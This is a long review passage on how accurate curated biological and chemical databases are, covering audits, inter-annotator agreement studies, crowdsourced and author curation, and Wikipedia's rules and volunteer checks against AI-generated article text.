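Reguly and colleagues also measured omissions and found them more common than wrong entries. They compared their collection with three other databases, using the 1,773 papers it shared with at least one of them. Their collection lacked 5–20% of the interactions, depending on the comparison, and the other databases lacked 36–50%. A database can therefore have a precision of about 96% and still lack a third or more of what it should contain. These figures don't count interactions that all the databases missed.

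### Checks that don't need the paper

Reading papers is slow, so databases also run programs that look for impossible or suspicious entries. EcoCyc has 19 such programs, which find EC numbers that are malformed or don't exist, citations that aren't valid PubMed identifiers, and chromosome positions beyond the chromosome's end. The programs repair many of these errors automatically. Keseler and colleagues thought the programs were unlikely to find the factual errors that the validators found. ArtQ's incorrect term, for example, is in the Gene Ontology and is attached to a real protein with a real citation.

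ChEMBL, a database of how compounds act on proteins and living systems, shows the limits of such rules for numerical data. *Activity, assay and target data curation and quality in the ChEMBL database* (Papadatos, Gaulton and colleagues, 2015) describes a series of checks on more than 13 million records. One check flagged 187,108 values outside the usual range for their type, although some of those may be correct. For common measures of potency, the range runs from 0.01 nanomolar to 100 micromolar, a factor of ten million. If a curator enters 50 nanomolar as 50 micromolar, the value is a thousand times too high but still within the range, so this check would not flag it.

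A more direct check for this mistake compares records from different papers on the same compound and protein, and flags any that are otherwise identical but differ by a factor of exactly a thousand or a million. It flagged only 382 records. The check needs a second record for comparison, so it can't test a value that only one paper reports. It also doesn't show whether the curator or the author made the mistake. In one case, authors had quoted earlier measurements with the wrong units, and ChEMBL's curators had copied them as printed.

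*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) compares the results of such checks with a curated reference. Its data describe crystals whose stiffness and electrical response vary with direction, so each number needs a direction label. Automatic checks had accepted 112 values from three papers, but 17 were demonstrably wrong. Eleven were correct numbers with the wrong direction label, and four were a factor of ten too small because of a unit error. Further checks based on crystal symmetry and other physical rules still missed nine defective values. Symmetry rules out some labels for a given crystal, but it can't detect a wrong choice among the rest.

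A rule can also find an error without showing how to correct it. In *LitMOF*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) studied databases of metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal atoms and organic linking molecules. They cite an earlier check that found violations of basic bonding rules in 51% of entries across 14 databases. To repair such entries, they built a system of language-model agents that reads the original papers. For one crystal, the database's file contained 16 linking molecules in the repeating unit because it recorded alternative positions of the same molecules as separate molecules. The bonding rules could reject that structure, but the correct number, 12, had to be inferred from the chemical formula in the paper.

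### Recent audits

Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, audited CIViC, a database on the medical meaning of mutations in cancer. Anyone can contribute to it, and a small team of expert editors reviews the entries. Of 90 entries drawn at random, including some that editors had not yet accepted, seven (7.8%) needed revision. Given the sample size, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

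This rate is much higher than the 1.58% for EcoCyc and CGD, but Reisle and colleagues counted more kinds of error. They classified 66 faulty entries from a larger set that a language model had flagged. In 44%, the problem was specificity, for example when an entry said "breast cancer" but the paper described a particular type. Another 26% needed a format that CIViC introduced only in 2023 for combinations of mutations, so many had been correct when curators made them. Only 24% were ordinary human errors, such as naming the wrong disease or a drug the study had not tested. If the random sample had the same mixture, its rate of ordinary errors would be about 2%, close to the rate Keseler and colleagues found.

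Bad citations, which Keseler and colleagues set aside, can be much more common elsewhere. ClinVar is a public archive to which laboratories submit judgements about whether genetic variants cause disease. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Meta-research on Evolving Evidence Behind Genetic Variant (Re)Classification*, checked 339 citations for seven variants in two genes linked to breast cancer. The cited paper did not mention the variant in 41 cases, and mentioned it without classifying it in another 99. The judgements may still be correct, since laboratories can rely on unpublished data, but a reader can't confirm them from those papers. Laboratories had reclassified all seven variants from uncertain to harmful or probably harmful, so they are a special group.

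Correcting a database after an audit doesn't guarantee a lower error rate at the next one. *ORCHID* (2026) describes an audit of a collection of materials data in which language-model agents searched for errors and compared each suspected one with the printed page. The error rate for units, measurement conditions and uncertainties was 18.2% in the first round and 23.6% after corrections. These figures aren't comparable, because the second round also counted missing temperatures and labels that had lost their basis. But the second round showed that some corrections had introduced new errors, so the team sampled another 155 of the changed records.

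### Errors that two databases share

Comparing databases with each other is a less laborious way to look for mistakes. Papadatos and colleagues describe a study of ChEMBL and two other databases that had extracted data from the same papers. The study identified cases where two databases agreed and the third did not. The databases disagreed most often about the compound's structure, followed by the protein's identity, the value and the type of measurement. Like a majority vote, this comparison misses errors that all three databases share, and it flags the wrong database when two share an error.

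Databases copy from each other. BindingDB imports suitable data from ChEMBL, and ChEMBL has imported data from about 1,900 patents that BindingDB curated. Matching entries in the two databases may therefore come from one person's reading of one document.

Genesis Molecular AI's *RUBY* (2026) describes how the company audited both databases against their sources to prepare training data for a model that predicts how strongly compounds act on proteins. Of 5.9 million data points, 41.9% passed and the company removed or withheld 8.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because the company could open only some of the sources and some points had no source document to check. Of the points that passed, the company checked 68% against only an abstract or a supplement.

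The audit still found errors that no comparison between the two databases could have revealed. Of 15 records sampled from one patent, 10 showed a chemical made on the way to the tested compound instead of the compound itself. Another patent reported measurements for 885 compounds that block a protein called FLAP, but both databases had assigned all 885 to flap endonuclease 1, an unrelated protein with a similar name. A check for valid identifiers would have passed every record because flap endonuclease 1 exists, but checking the records against the patent revealed the error.

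## Experiments in which several people annotate the same papers

Having a second person curate the same paper without seeing the first person's entries reveals some of the omissions that most audits miss. Researchers have tried this with trained curators and with people who have no background in biology.

### Curators who choose different terms

In *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA*, Camon, Barrell and colleagues (2005) measured how consistently curators used the Gene Ontology, which then had about 18,000 terms. Three curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute each gave a colleague ten papers they had already curated, and the colleague curated them again without seeing the first set of terms. The two curators chose exactly the same term in 39% of cases. In 19%, one curator's term was a broader or narrower version of the other's, and in 43% the terms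 differed in some other way.

The three then reviewed the results together. They judged 94% of the terms correct and found that curators had recorded 72% of the terms the papers supported. Omissions can therefore explain most of the disagreement, and wrong entries only a small part of it. Suppose a set of papers supports 100 terms and two curators independently find 72 each, with no wrong entries. About 52 terms will be on both lists and about 92 on at least one, so 44% of the terms on the combined list will come from only one curator.

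The second reading helps a database mainly by adding the extra 20 terms. A rule that kept only the terms both curators chose would discard these and leave 52, fewer than either curator found alone. The true recall may also be below 72%, because the group could count a term as missed only if one of the three had thought of it.

Wiegers, Davis and colleagues (2009), in *Text mining and manual curation of chemical-gene-disease networks*, measured precision and recall at the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which records how chemicals affect genes and diseases. Three curators each read the same 112 papers. All three agreed on whether a paper contained anything to curate for 86 of the papers (77%). Their average precision was 91% and their average recall was 71%.

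These averages don't show how much the curators' output differed. One extracted 828 records, another 2,330 and the third 3,039. The curator with 828 still had a recall of 62%, because the calculation gave every paper equal weight. Four of the papers contained between 100 and 1,000 interactions each, so a curator could skip most of a very large table without lowering the average much. The scoring also counted a wrong interaction as correct if all three curators entered it, because the lead curator ruled only on interactions they disagreed about.

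### Why agreement was higher in the CRAFT corpus

Annotators of the CRAFT corpus, a collection of 97 biomedical articles for training and testing text-mining software, agreed far more often. *Concept annotation in the CRAFT corpus* (Bada, Eckert and colleagues, 2012) reports that agreement stayed above 90% for most of the vocabularies they used, after a short period with each one. Two annotations counted as a match only if they covered exactly the same words and used the same term.

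CRAFT's annotators marked every mention of a concept, so the words they had to classify were on the page, whereas Camon's curators had to decide what an experiment established about a protein, often by combining several parts of the paper. CRAFT's annotators also worked from a single set of detailed guidelines and met about once a week to review their work. Camon's curators had learned to annotate according to their own confidence, which varied with how well they knew the subject.

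Most of CRAFT's agreement figures compare a colleague's annotations with the same annotations after the lead annotator had corrected the ones that seemed wrong. Someone who sees a plausible answer may accept it without having chosen it independently. For three articles, two people worked separately, using Gene Ontology terms for processes and functions, and their agreement was 83.4%, 83.9% and 78.0%. Bada and colleagues point out that these figures are in line with earlier ones for the same terms, which were the hardest to apply and on which agreement had not reliably reached 90%. Three articles are too few to settle whether the usual procedure inflated the scores.

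The way of calculating agreement also widens the gap. CRAFT used the F score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For two annotators, this equals twice the number of matching annotations divided by the total number the two made. If two people each make 100 annotations and 82 match, the F score is 82%, but the matches make up only 69% of the 118 different annotations on their combined list. If Camon's 39% is a share of the combined list, it corresponds to an F score of about 56%.

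Since every mention counts, one decision about a term can also change the score for a whole article. In one article, agreement fell sharply because one annotator labelled several dozen mentions of a type of white blood cell "granulocyte" and another labelled them "mature neutrophil", a narrower term.

Training makes annotators label text more alike, but this improves the annotations only if they learn the right rule. One CRAFT annotator labelled phrases such as "serine 132", which refers to a position in a protein chain, with the term for the free molecule serine. A second biologist might well have chosen the same wrong term, and the two would have agreed perfectly. The lead annotator, a specialist in ontologies, noticed and explained the distinction. Bada and colleagues argue that biologists may never consider such distinctions, so they preferred review by a specialist to a second annotation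 by another biologist.

Giving annotators more information doesn't necessarily make them agree more. In *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018) had three trained curators translate 463 short descriptions of animal anatomy into ontology terms. The curators first saw only the descriptions, then repeated the work with access to the full papers and any other source. Each curator changed the annotations for more than half of the descriptions, but agreement among the three did not change significantly.

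The three curators then discussed their answers and agreed on a consensus to serve as the gold standard. To test it, six of the original papers' authors ranked five unlabelled sets of annotations for 55 descriptions: the consensus, each curator's own version and a program's output. They ranked the consensus first 21 times. Its average rank was 2.55, compared with 2.62 for the best individual curator, so the discussion brought the annotations only slightly closer to what the authors had meant.

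Dahdul and colleagues swap two figures when they cite Camon's results, reporting that 43% of the terms are related and 19% are unrelated. Anyone who relied on the citation would think the curators had agreed much more closely than they did.

### Paid workers and volunteers marking disease names

Untrained annotators usually get a narrower task. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) paid Mechanical Turk workers six cents an abstract to highlight every mention of a disease. Experts had already annotated the same abstracts for the NCBI Disease Corpus, which served as the gold standard. The experts had also linked each mention to a standard vocabulary, but the workers didn't have to.

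Workers had to pass a short test and then practise on four abstracts, after which they saw what they had missed or wrongly marked. Of the 346 people who took the test, 145 passed and took part. Each of the other 589 abstracts was annotated by 15 of them. The average worker's F score was 0.764. A phrase counted as correct only if it matched the experts' phrase exactly, so "breast cancer" was wrong where the experts had marked "early onset breast cancer".

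The experimenters combined the answers by keeping each phrase that a minimum number of workers had highlighted. The choice of minimum made a large difference:

| Workers who must highlight a phrase | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 15 | 43.6% | 98.0% |
| At least 6 of 15 | 86.2% | 88.3% |
| All 15 | 98.4% | 26.9% |

Requiring at least six workers to highlight the same phrase gave the best F score, 0.872. The experimenters chose this minimum by comparing the results of every possible minimum with the gold standard, so a project without a gold standard would have to guess. Six is less than a majority, which would be eight. A worker can easily overlook a phrase, but six people are unlikely to highlight exactly the same words without a good reason. Counting every worker who marked nothing as a vote against the phrase would therefore discard many correct answers.

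The F score was about 0.78 with one worker per abstract and 0.87 with eight. Going from eight to fifteen brought no further improvement. Some of the remaining errors may have come from inconsistencies in the experts' gold standard, which more votes can't correct. In one sentence, 13 of the 15 workers highlighted "febrile convulsions", which counted as wrong because the experts had not marked it, although they had marked "benign familial infantile convulsions" in another abstract. In another sentence, 11 workers highlighted "X-linked recessive Lesch-Nyhan syndrome" where the experts had marked only "Lesch-Nyhan syndrome", although the experts often included such qualifiers elsewhere.

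Good and colleagues also trained a program to recognise disease names, once on the experts' labels and once on the workers' combined labels. Its F score was 0.785 with the experts' labels and 0.739 with the workers'. The 100 test abstracts came from the experts' collection, so the program trained on expert labels had an advantage wherever the experts followed a convention that the workers didn't know.

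Tsueng, Nanis and colleagues (2016), in *Citizen Science for Mining the Biomedical Literature*, gave the same task and nearly the same abstracts to 212 volunteers on a website called Mark2Cure, again with about 15 people per abstract. The average volunteer scored 0.761, almost exactly the same as the average paid worker. The best rule was again to keep phrases that at least 40% of annotators had marked, but it produced a lower combined F score of 0.836.

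The combined annotations of two volunteers per abstract had an F score of 0.690. Adding a third volunteer raised it to 0.783, the largest gain from adding any one person. Two volunteers who disagree can't form a majority, which probably explains much of this gain. Tsueng and colleagues suggest that the paid workers' combined answers were better because the instructions and incentives differed. Paid workers who did badly could be blocked or lose access to future jobs, whereas Mark2Cure let everyone continue. Some volunteers also had trouble with the highlighting tool and marked "colorectal" and "cancer" as separate diseases.

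### Errors that the workers could not see

Workers can also vote correctly on the question they were asked and still produce a wrong record. *Hybrid curation of gene–mutation relations combining automated extraction and crowdsourcing* (Burger, Doughty and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail one of the Mechanical Turk experiments that Hirschman and colleagues later reviewed. Burger's team aimed for at least 90% precision and 70% recall, to match the performance of the curators in Camon's and Wiegers's studies.

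One program searched 275 abstracts for human genes and gave each gene an identifier from a reference database. Another searched for mutations and recorded the original building block of the DNA or protein, its replacement and its position. The experimenters paired every gene in an abstract with every mutation in the same abstract. This produced 1,078 pairs, of which about a third were correct. The experimenters tolerated so many wrong pairs because workers could reject a wrong pair but could not add a missing one.

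Five workers then judged whether the abstract connected each pair, and the experimenters gave more weight to workers who did well on the control items. With one worker per pair, 74.3% of the answers matched a gold standard made by experts. Two workers raised this to 81.6%, three to 82.7%, four to 84.2% and five to 85.3%. Rejecting every pair would have scored 65.6%, and the best single worker scored 88.8%. In a simulation, dropping workers who did worse than chance on the control items raised the combined accuracy to 86.0% and cut the cost per abstract from $1.89 to $0.97.

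The gold standard listed gene identifiers and exact mutations, but workers saw only highlighted words. Three of the experimenters therefore rechecked the pairs on which the workers and the gold standard disagreed, judging only what the workers had seen. When all three agreed, they used their own answer to correct the score, which raised the workers' combined accuracy to 90.6%. This figure is probably a little too high, because nobody rechecked the pairs on which the workers and the gold standard agreed.

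Workers could answer correctly and still approve a false record. One abstract described a change from T to C at position 59 of the DNA, which replaced one amino acid with another in the protein. The program recorded the right amino acids but gave their position as 59, although amino acids are numbered separately. The position was not highlighted, so a worker who correctly saw that the gene and the mutation belonged together would approve the wrong record. The program had taken the position from elsewhere in the text for 120 mutations, and 82 of those positions were wrong.

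With all the pairs included, precision was 71.9% and recall was 78.8%. Removing the 226 pairs that involved those 120 mutations raised precision to 82.3% but lowered recall to 71.4%, since some of the removed pairs were correct. The workers had approved 385 of the remaining pairs, of which 68 did not match the gold standard:

| Reason for the mismatch | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The mutation was not in a human gene | 23 |
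| The software had assigned the wrong gene identifier | 21 |
| The mutation was outside the protein-coding part of a gene | 11 |
| The workers had misjudged the pair | 10 |
| The gold standard was missing information | 3 |

The workers could not see the identifiers, and the instructions had not told them to reject mutations in other species. Together, these two problems account for 44 of the 68 mismatches. Even if the workers had rejected the 10 pairs they misjudged, precision would have risen only from 82.3% to 84.5%, still short of the 90% target.

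Adding votes makes the group more likely to give the best answer to the question on the screen. If a record has the wrong identifier but the abstract does connect the highlighted gene and mutation, a sixth careful worker will also say yes, and the record's approval will look even more secure. Extra votes also do little to fix most of the omissions. Counting all the pairs, the system missed 94 of the 444 relations in the gold standard. Workers wrongly rejected 21 of these and never saw the other 73 in the correct form.

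Burger and colleagues suggest showing workers more of the record and asking them to check the mutation before judging its connection to the gene. They also suggest having an expert review the approved pairs with the identifier and position displayed. Hirschman and colleagues describe a similar experiment that worked well. Five workers used the information leaflets for 700 drugs to judge which conditions each drug was meant to treat, with 96% precision and 89% recall.

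### Using disagreement to find difficult items

Votes can also show which items an expert should look at. In Snapshot Serengeti, volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. An average of 27 people looked at each picture and chose from 48 species or groups. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) took the answer with the most votes for each picture and found that it matched the experts' answer for 97.9% of 3,829 randomly chosen pictures.

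In the experiments on text, most of the improvement came from the first few annotators. The photographs continued to benefit from larger groups:

| Experiment | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Disease names, paid workers (Good and colleagues) | F score 0.78 with one | 0.87 with eight or more |
| Disease names, volunteers (Tsueng and colleagues) | F score 0.69 with two, 0.78 with three | 0.84 with about 15 |
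| Gene–mutation pairs (Burger and colleagues) | 74% correct with one, 82% with two | 85% with five |
| Animals in photographs (Swanson and colleagues) | 85% correct with one, 90% with five | 95% with ten, 98% with more than 20 |

Volunteers were right about the photographs 85% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 97% of the time. The actual figure was 90%, because some photographs misled many people at once.

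To find these pictures, Swanson and colleagues calculated how evenly the votes were spread. If S is the number of different species that volunteers named and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i, the score is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S.

The disagreement score is 0 when everyone names the same animal and 1 when the votes divide equally. If nine of ten people say "wildebeest" and one says "buffalo", the score is 0.47. If they split six to four, it is 0.97. Among pictures with scores below 0.5, 99.8% of the winning answers were correct, compared with 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. An expert who looked only at the pictures with high scores would find most of the mistakes. Pictures that even experts could not identify tended to have many votes for "nothing here".

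The comparison with experts has some weaknesses. Only 135 of the pictures had answers from more than one expert. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the vote or found a picture difficult, but nobody rechecked the other pictures, so any mistake that the expert and the vote shared on those counted as a correct answer. The analysis also left out the 6% of pictures in which volunteers typically reported more than one species.

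The overall accuracy mostly reflects common animals. Volunteers' combined answers were right for every giraffe, but for only 70% of the pictures labelled as jackals and 50% of those labelled as aardwolves. For some of the rarest species, accuracy remained low even with 30 volunteers. The results may not apply to other camera projects, since *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports that accuracy depends on the cameras' settings and locations.

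Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses disagreement in a similar way on its website Cochrane Crowd. Volunteers read titles and abstracts to find randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. A record usually needs three or four identical answers in a row to be classified. If anyone breaks the sequence or answers "unsure", an experienced volunteer called a resolver decides. Cochrane (2016) reported that the crowd correctly identified 99.1% of trials and 99.0% of records that were not trials.

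Those figures still allow a noticeable number of wrong entries when trials are rare. *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials* estimates that trials make up about 4% of the results of a broad search of Embase, a medical database. In 1,000 such records, the crowd would find nearly all 40 trials but also accept about 10 other papers, for a precision of about 80%. In practice, software removes many obvious cases first, which leaves the volunteers with harder ones. It also discards records that it rates as less than 10% likely to be trials, and the volunteers can't recover a trial that it discards by mistake.

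A more difficult task exposed a weakness in the final step, the expert's review. In *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues (2021) asked 78 volunteers to find studies about training health workers to monitor babies' heart rates during labour. A team of researchers screened the same 9,546 records, and the 50 studies they finally included served as the gold standard. Each of the 50 received at least one answer of "potentially relevant" or "unsure" from the volunteers. The volunteers' disagreement had correctly identified the difficult records, but the single expert resolver wrongly rejected eight of the 50 studies, so the system found only 84%.

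The researchers repeated the task with 85 new volunteers and two resolvers, and kept any disputed record that either resolver considered relevant. This time the resolvers rejected none of the 50 studies, but the volunteers unanimously rejected two, which the resolvers therefore never saw. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial with 280 participants on the same website, people working alone missed 13% of relevant studies. If three people each missed 13% independently, they would all miss the same study only about once in 450 cases. Two in 50 is a small number from a different task, but it suggests that some abstracts misled all three readers.

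## What volunteer projects show in operation

Unlike those experiments, which needed annotators only for a fixed set of papers or pictures, a database needs contributors for as long as researchers keep publishing. Most biologists who tried to operate a database with expert volunteers ran short of them before anyone could measure the quality of their work.

### Appeals that few scientists answered

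*Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (Karp, 2016) reviews twenty years of attempts to pass curation to the crowd or to papers' authors, in response to a proposal that databases do this to save money. The Genome Sequence Database built a tool that let scientists annotate sequences, but it received few annotations and closed some years later, partly for that reason. The Saccharomyces Genome Database, which covers baker's yeast, wrote submission software after researchers at a conference encouraged the idea, then withdrew it because so little arrived. EcoCyc and its sister database MetaCyc asked authors only to review entries that curators had already made from their papers, and gave up because so few replied.

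EcoliWiki, a wiki on the genes, proteins and strains of *E. coli*, got further. From 2007 to 2010, an average of 46 people made 583 updates a year. From 2013 to 2015, the yearly averages were 10 people and 76 updates. Updates per contributor also fell, from about 13 a year to fewer than eight. Activity declined even though the director persistently promoted the wiki at conferences. Other projects have also stalled after a good start, including the Perovskite Database of solar-cell measurements, which came to a halt after 2021.

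Karp concluded that crowdsourced curation "is not a successful model for biological databases". Almost all the evidence concerns how much volunteers contributed. None of these cases shows that volunteers entered wrong data, because they entered too little for anyone to check. Karp, who works on EcoCyc and MetaCyc, also had a stake in the question, because the professional curators of those databases depend on federal grants that had just shrunk by 18% and 27%. The EcoliWiki figures came from that project's own director, though, so any bias is more likely to lie in which projects Karp chose to discuss.

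These failed projects all asked scientists to do expert work unpaid. Mark2Cure and Cochrane Crowd found plenty of volunteers to help with scientific literature by doing smaller tasks that needed little or no training.

### Authors enter, curators check

Karp made an exception for authors, who know the work best and gain most from publicity for it. The databases that had some success asked them close to the time of publication:

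| Database | What authors are asked to enter | Response |
|---|---|---|
| FlyBase (fruit flies) | The genes studied and the kinds of data in the paper | 44% of requests over nine months |
| PomBase (fission yeast) | A full set of annotations | 18% in 2013, 50% in early 2019 |
| WormBase (roundworms) | Phenotypes, the observable effects of changing a gene | 16% of requests |
| TAIR (the plant *Arabidopsis*) | Gene Ontology terms, when submitting a paper to a journal | 87 authors and 98 papers in 2015 |

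PomBase asks for the most work and has the highest response rate, so the size of the request can't be what matters most. Lock and colleagues credit several practices. A named curator signs each invitation and addresses the author personally. Reminders follow every few months, and some authors have curated a paper only after the fourth or fifth. New entries usually appear on the website within a week. But Lock and colleagues acknowledge that PomBase introduced these changes side by side and had no control group, so nobody can tell which of them raised the rate. The field may also explain much of the high response rate. About 2,000 people work on fission yeast, and 81% of those who answered a 2013 survey used PomBase every day or every week. A database with more scattered users could copy every email and still get far fewer replies. Sending reminders to a random half of the authors would be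 an easy way to measure how much reminders contribute.

A lower response rate can still produce a useful amount of data, at least for a while. Lee, Howe and colleagues (2017), in *WormBase 2017*, report that WormBase sent 2,282 requests over two years, one for each paper that needed phenotype curation, and received data for 362 papers (16%), or about 180 a year. WormBase's own curators manage about 120 papers a year for each type of data, while about 250 new ones appear, so the authors' contribution was larger than the average annual shortfall of 130. But 2,282 papers is roughly nine years' worth at 250 a year. Once WormBase has worked through its backlog, the same response rate would bring in data for only about 40 papers a year.

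Neither response rate measures the quality of the entries. PomBase has some evidence of quality because a professional curator checks every submission. Lock and colleagues found that curators often added to authors' annotations but rarely had to change them, and could name only a few corrections from several months of checking. In one, an author had recorded a mutant as resistant to a chemical because it grew better than another mutant. The author had understood the experiment but not PomBase's rule that mutants are always compared with ordinary yeast, and this mutant's growth was normal by that comparison.

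Authors also catch curators' mistakes. A curator who copies an earlier annotation to save typing may forget to change the evidence code or the experimental conditions, or may attach a result to the wrong version of a gene. The author remembers which mutant was which. Because the two tend to make mistakes for different reasons, the author's review is a useful second check.

Like the EcoCyc audit, this record includes only the errors someone noticed, and Lock and colleagues don't give the total needed to calculate an error rate. A plausible wrong term could get past both author and curator. Canto also prevents some errors before review by hiding from authors nearly 15,000 Gene Ontology terms that don't apply to fission yeast.

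When authors annotate their own papers, omissions are a bigger problem than errors. Lock and colleagues saw no difference in accuracy between authors and professionals, but found authors much less likely to annotate a paper fully. Burger and colleagues cite an experiment at MINT, a database of protein interactions, in which authors recorded 57% of the interactions in a gold standard and curators recorded 87%. Curators had made the gold standard, presumably following their own idea of which interactions were worth recording, so the comparison may favor them somewhat. Even so, authors left out a large share of what they had found.

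A curator who only checks the author's entries leaves the database with at most 57% of the interactions. Also reading the paper for missing ones could raise the total to about 94%, if the author and curator miss interactions independently (0.43 × 0.13, or about 6%, missed by both). Curators at PomBase do extend the authors' work, but that takes time, and PomBase's reminders already bring in as many submissions as the staff can check.

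Karp doubted that author curation saves money at all. Curating a database takes scientists away from the laboratory, and every author has to learn conventions that a professional curator learns once. In Karp's experience, some biologists with doctorates never became good curators even after long training. Lock and colleagues reply that the exchange between author and curator produces better annotations than either would alone, so the work isn't merely shifted from curators to authors. Neither side measured the total hours. FlyBase's authors save its curators two to three months of sorting papers each year, but that figure excludes the time the authors spent.

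Karp also objects that an author who made a mistake in a paper will probably repeat it in the database, while someone reading the paper for the first time may notice that something is wrong. PomBase's record can't rule this out, because an audit against the paper would not reveal such a mistake.

### Students who score points for finding errors

CACAO, the student competition, recruited contributors by making curation part of a university course. James Hu, who had struggled to recruit scientists for EcoliWiki, helped organise it. Over eight years, 792 people from 23 colleges and universities took part in 39 competitions (Ramsey, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021, *Crowdsourcing biocuration*). This isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that EcoliWiki struggled more because it asked busy researchers to contribute for nothing than because it was a wiki.

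The rules give students a reason to check each other's work. A student reads a paper and enters a gene's function on a public wiki, with a Gene Ontology term, the type of evidence and the citation. Students on other teams can challenge the entry and propose a correction. Teams score points for their own correct entries and for correctly fixing other teams' entries. Instructors mark every entry as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of changes, and only entries that pass go to the Gene Ontology's public database.

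A CACAO team that misses a rival's error gives up points, whereas in most kinds of review a reviewer who passes a bad entry loses nothing. The rules also deal with some omissions, because a student who notices an unrecorded finding can score by entering it. Students can't easily catch a misunderstanding they all share, such as a term that everyone in an introductory course misreads. Catching those errors depends on the judges, and there were 50 of them for 11,123 entries, or about 220 each.

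Of those entries, 4,913 (44%) reached the public database. This percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because judges refused even true entries if the database already had them or the paper supported a more specific term. The published totals don't show how many errors the rival teams caught, so it's unclear how much the challenges added to the judges' own review.

Ramsey and colleagues measured quality differently, by counting how many narrower terms the Gene Ontology lists beneath each term that students had used. By this measure, the students' terms were more specific than those in 255,958 other manual annotations. We would expect this because the judges insisted on the narrowest term. It doesn't show that the terms were right, since a very specific term can be wrong in more ways than a general one.

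The students' contribution is less than 2% of the size of that comparison set, and Ramsey and colleagues say they don't mean it to replace professional curation. It matters more where nobody funds a database. The students made nearly half of the roughly 1,000 annotations for viruses that infect bacteria. Participants also asked for terms the ontology lacked, which led to 49 new ones that curators have since used more than 650 times.

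### Articles instead of fields

Wikipedia is the one place where large numbers of unpaid people have written about genes. The Gene Wiki project created articles there that combine data copied automatically from databases with text by volunteers. Karp counted 6,830 editors, who had written 1.42 million words about more than 10,000 genes. Rfam, a database of RNA families, also uses Wikipedia for its descriptions. Karp accepted that Gene Wiki had succeeded but thought its success would be hard to transfer, because programs could not analyse its text the way they analyse a structured database.

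Free text is also harder to check. The invented sentence "Enzyme X, found mainly in the liver, breaks down Z rapidly and may also act on W" makes claims about where the enzyme occurs, what it acts on and how fast, plus a tentative claim about a second substrate. A single citation at the end may support only one of these. The checker has to separate the claims before looking for each one in the source, and two checkers may separate them differently. In a structured database, each claim would have its own entry, evidence code and citation.

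The checks that take less effort depend on that structure. A program can test whether an EC number exists, but it has no comparable rule for the word "rapidly". Redundant annotation is also harder with prose, because two volunteers who read the same paper might write different sentences that are both correct, leaving no identical answers to count. An empty Km field shows that a value is missing, while an article can omit the value without leaving an obvious gap.

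Free text lets a writer explain that two laboratories disagree or that a result is doubtful, which fixed fields often don't allow. A language model could now turn such sentences into records, but it might leave out the doubt, and someone would have to check the conversion as well as the original sentence.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Language models made it easy to produce fluent articles with citations, and English Wikipedia's volunteers responded with rules. The first guideline, from 24 November 2025, told editors not to use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it did not cover additions to existing articles. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded this guideline as a placeholder. In March 2026 they replaced it, by a vote of 40 to 2 according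 to Quartz, with one that bars text generated by language models from both new and existing articles.

The guideline's stated reason is that AI-generated text often breaks the site's main content policies. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales gave a similar reason in June, according to Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). He said that newer models invent less than older ones but that the problem remains "very, very bad". Some volunteers also want to preserve a body of human writing. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) lists this among the concerns of Ellia Lebleu, co-founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup.

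There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough. Readers can't tell from the finished article whether its editor stayed within these limits. UniProt, by contrast, is testing drafts that a model writes and the paper's own authors verify. UniProt knows who is checking each draft and why that person is qualified, which Wikipedia usually doesn't know about its editors.

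AI Cleanup, which began in 2023, looks for violations in several steps, which 林 (2026) describes in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report:

1. Volunteers notice stock phrases or odd formatting that are common in AI text.
2. They open the cited sources and check whether these support the sentences.
3. They search the article's history to find who added the passage, then look at that person's other recent additions.
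4. They ask the editor what happened, and correct or remove the text. They can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard.

Checking whether a source supports a claim finds errors that checking whether the source exists can't. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained AI-written paragraphs that cited works in German and French. The works were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A program that tested only whether each citation was real would have passed the article. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, though Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

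Wikipedia's editors don't treat an AI detector's score as proof. People sometimes write in the style that detectors look for, and a detector can miss text that someone has paraphrased or that comes from a model it wasn't built to recognise. Administrators can delete some AI-generated articles quickly, under a policy described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, but even a very high detector score isn't sufficient grounds. Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, takes the same view. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), it runs participants' edits through a detector called Pangram and automatically emails those whose text is flagged. It then uses the flags to decide which passages need a closer look.

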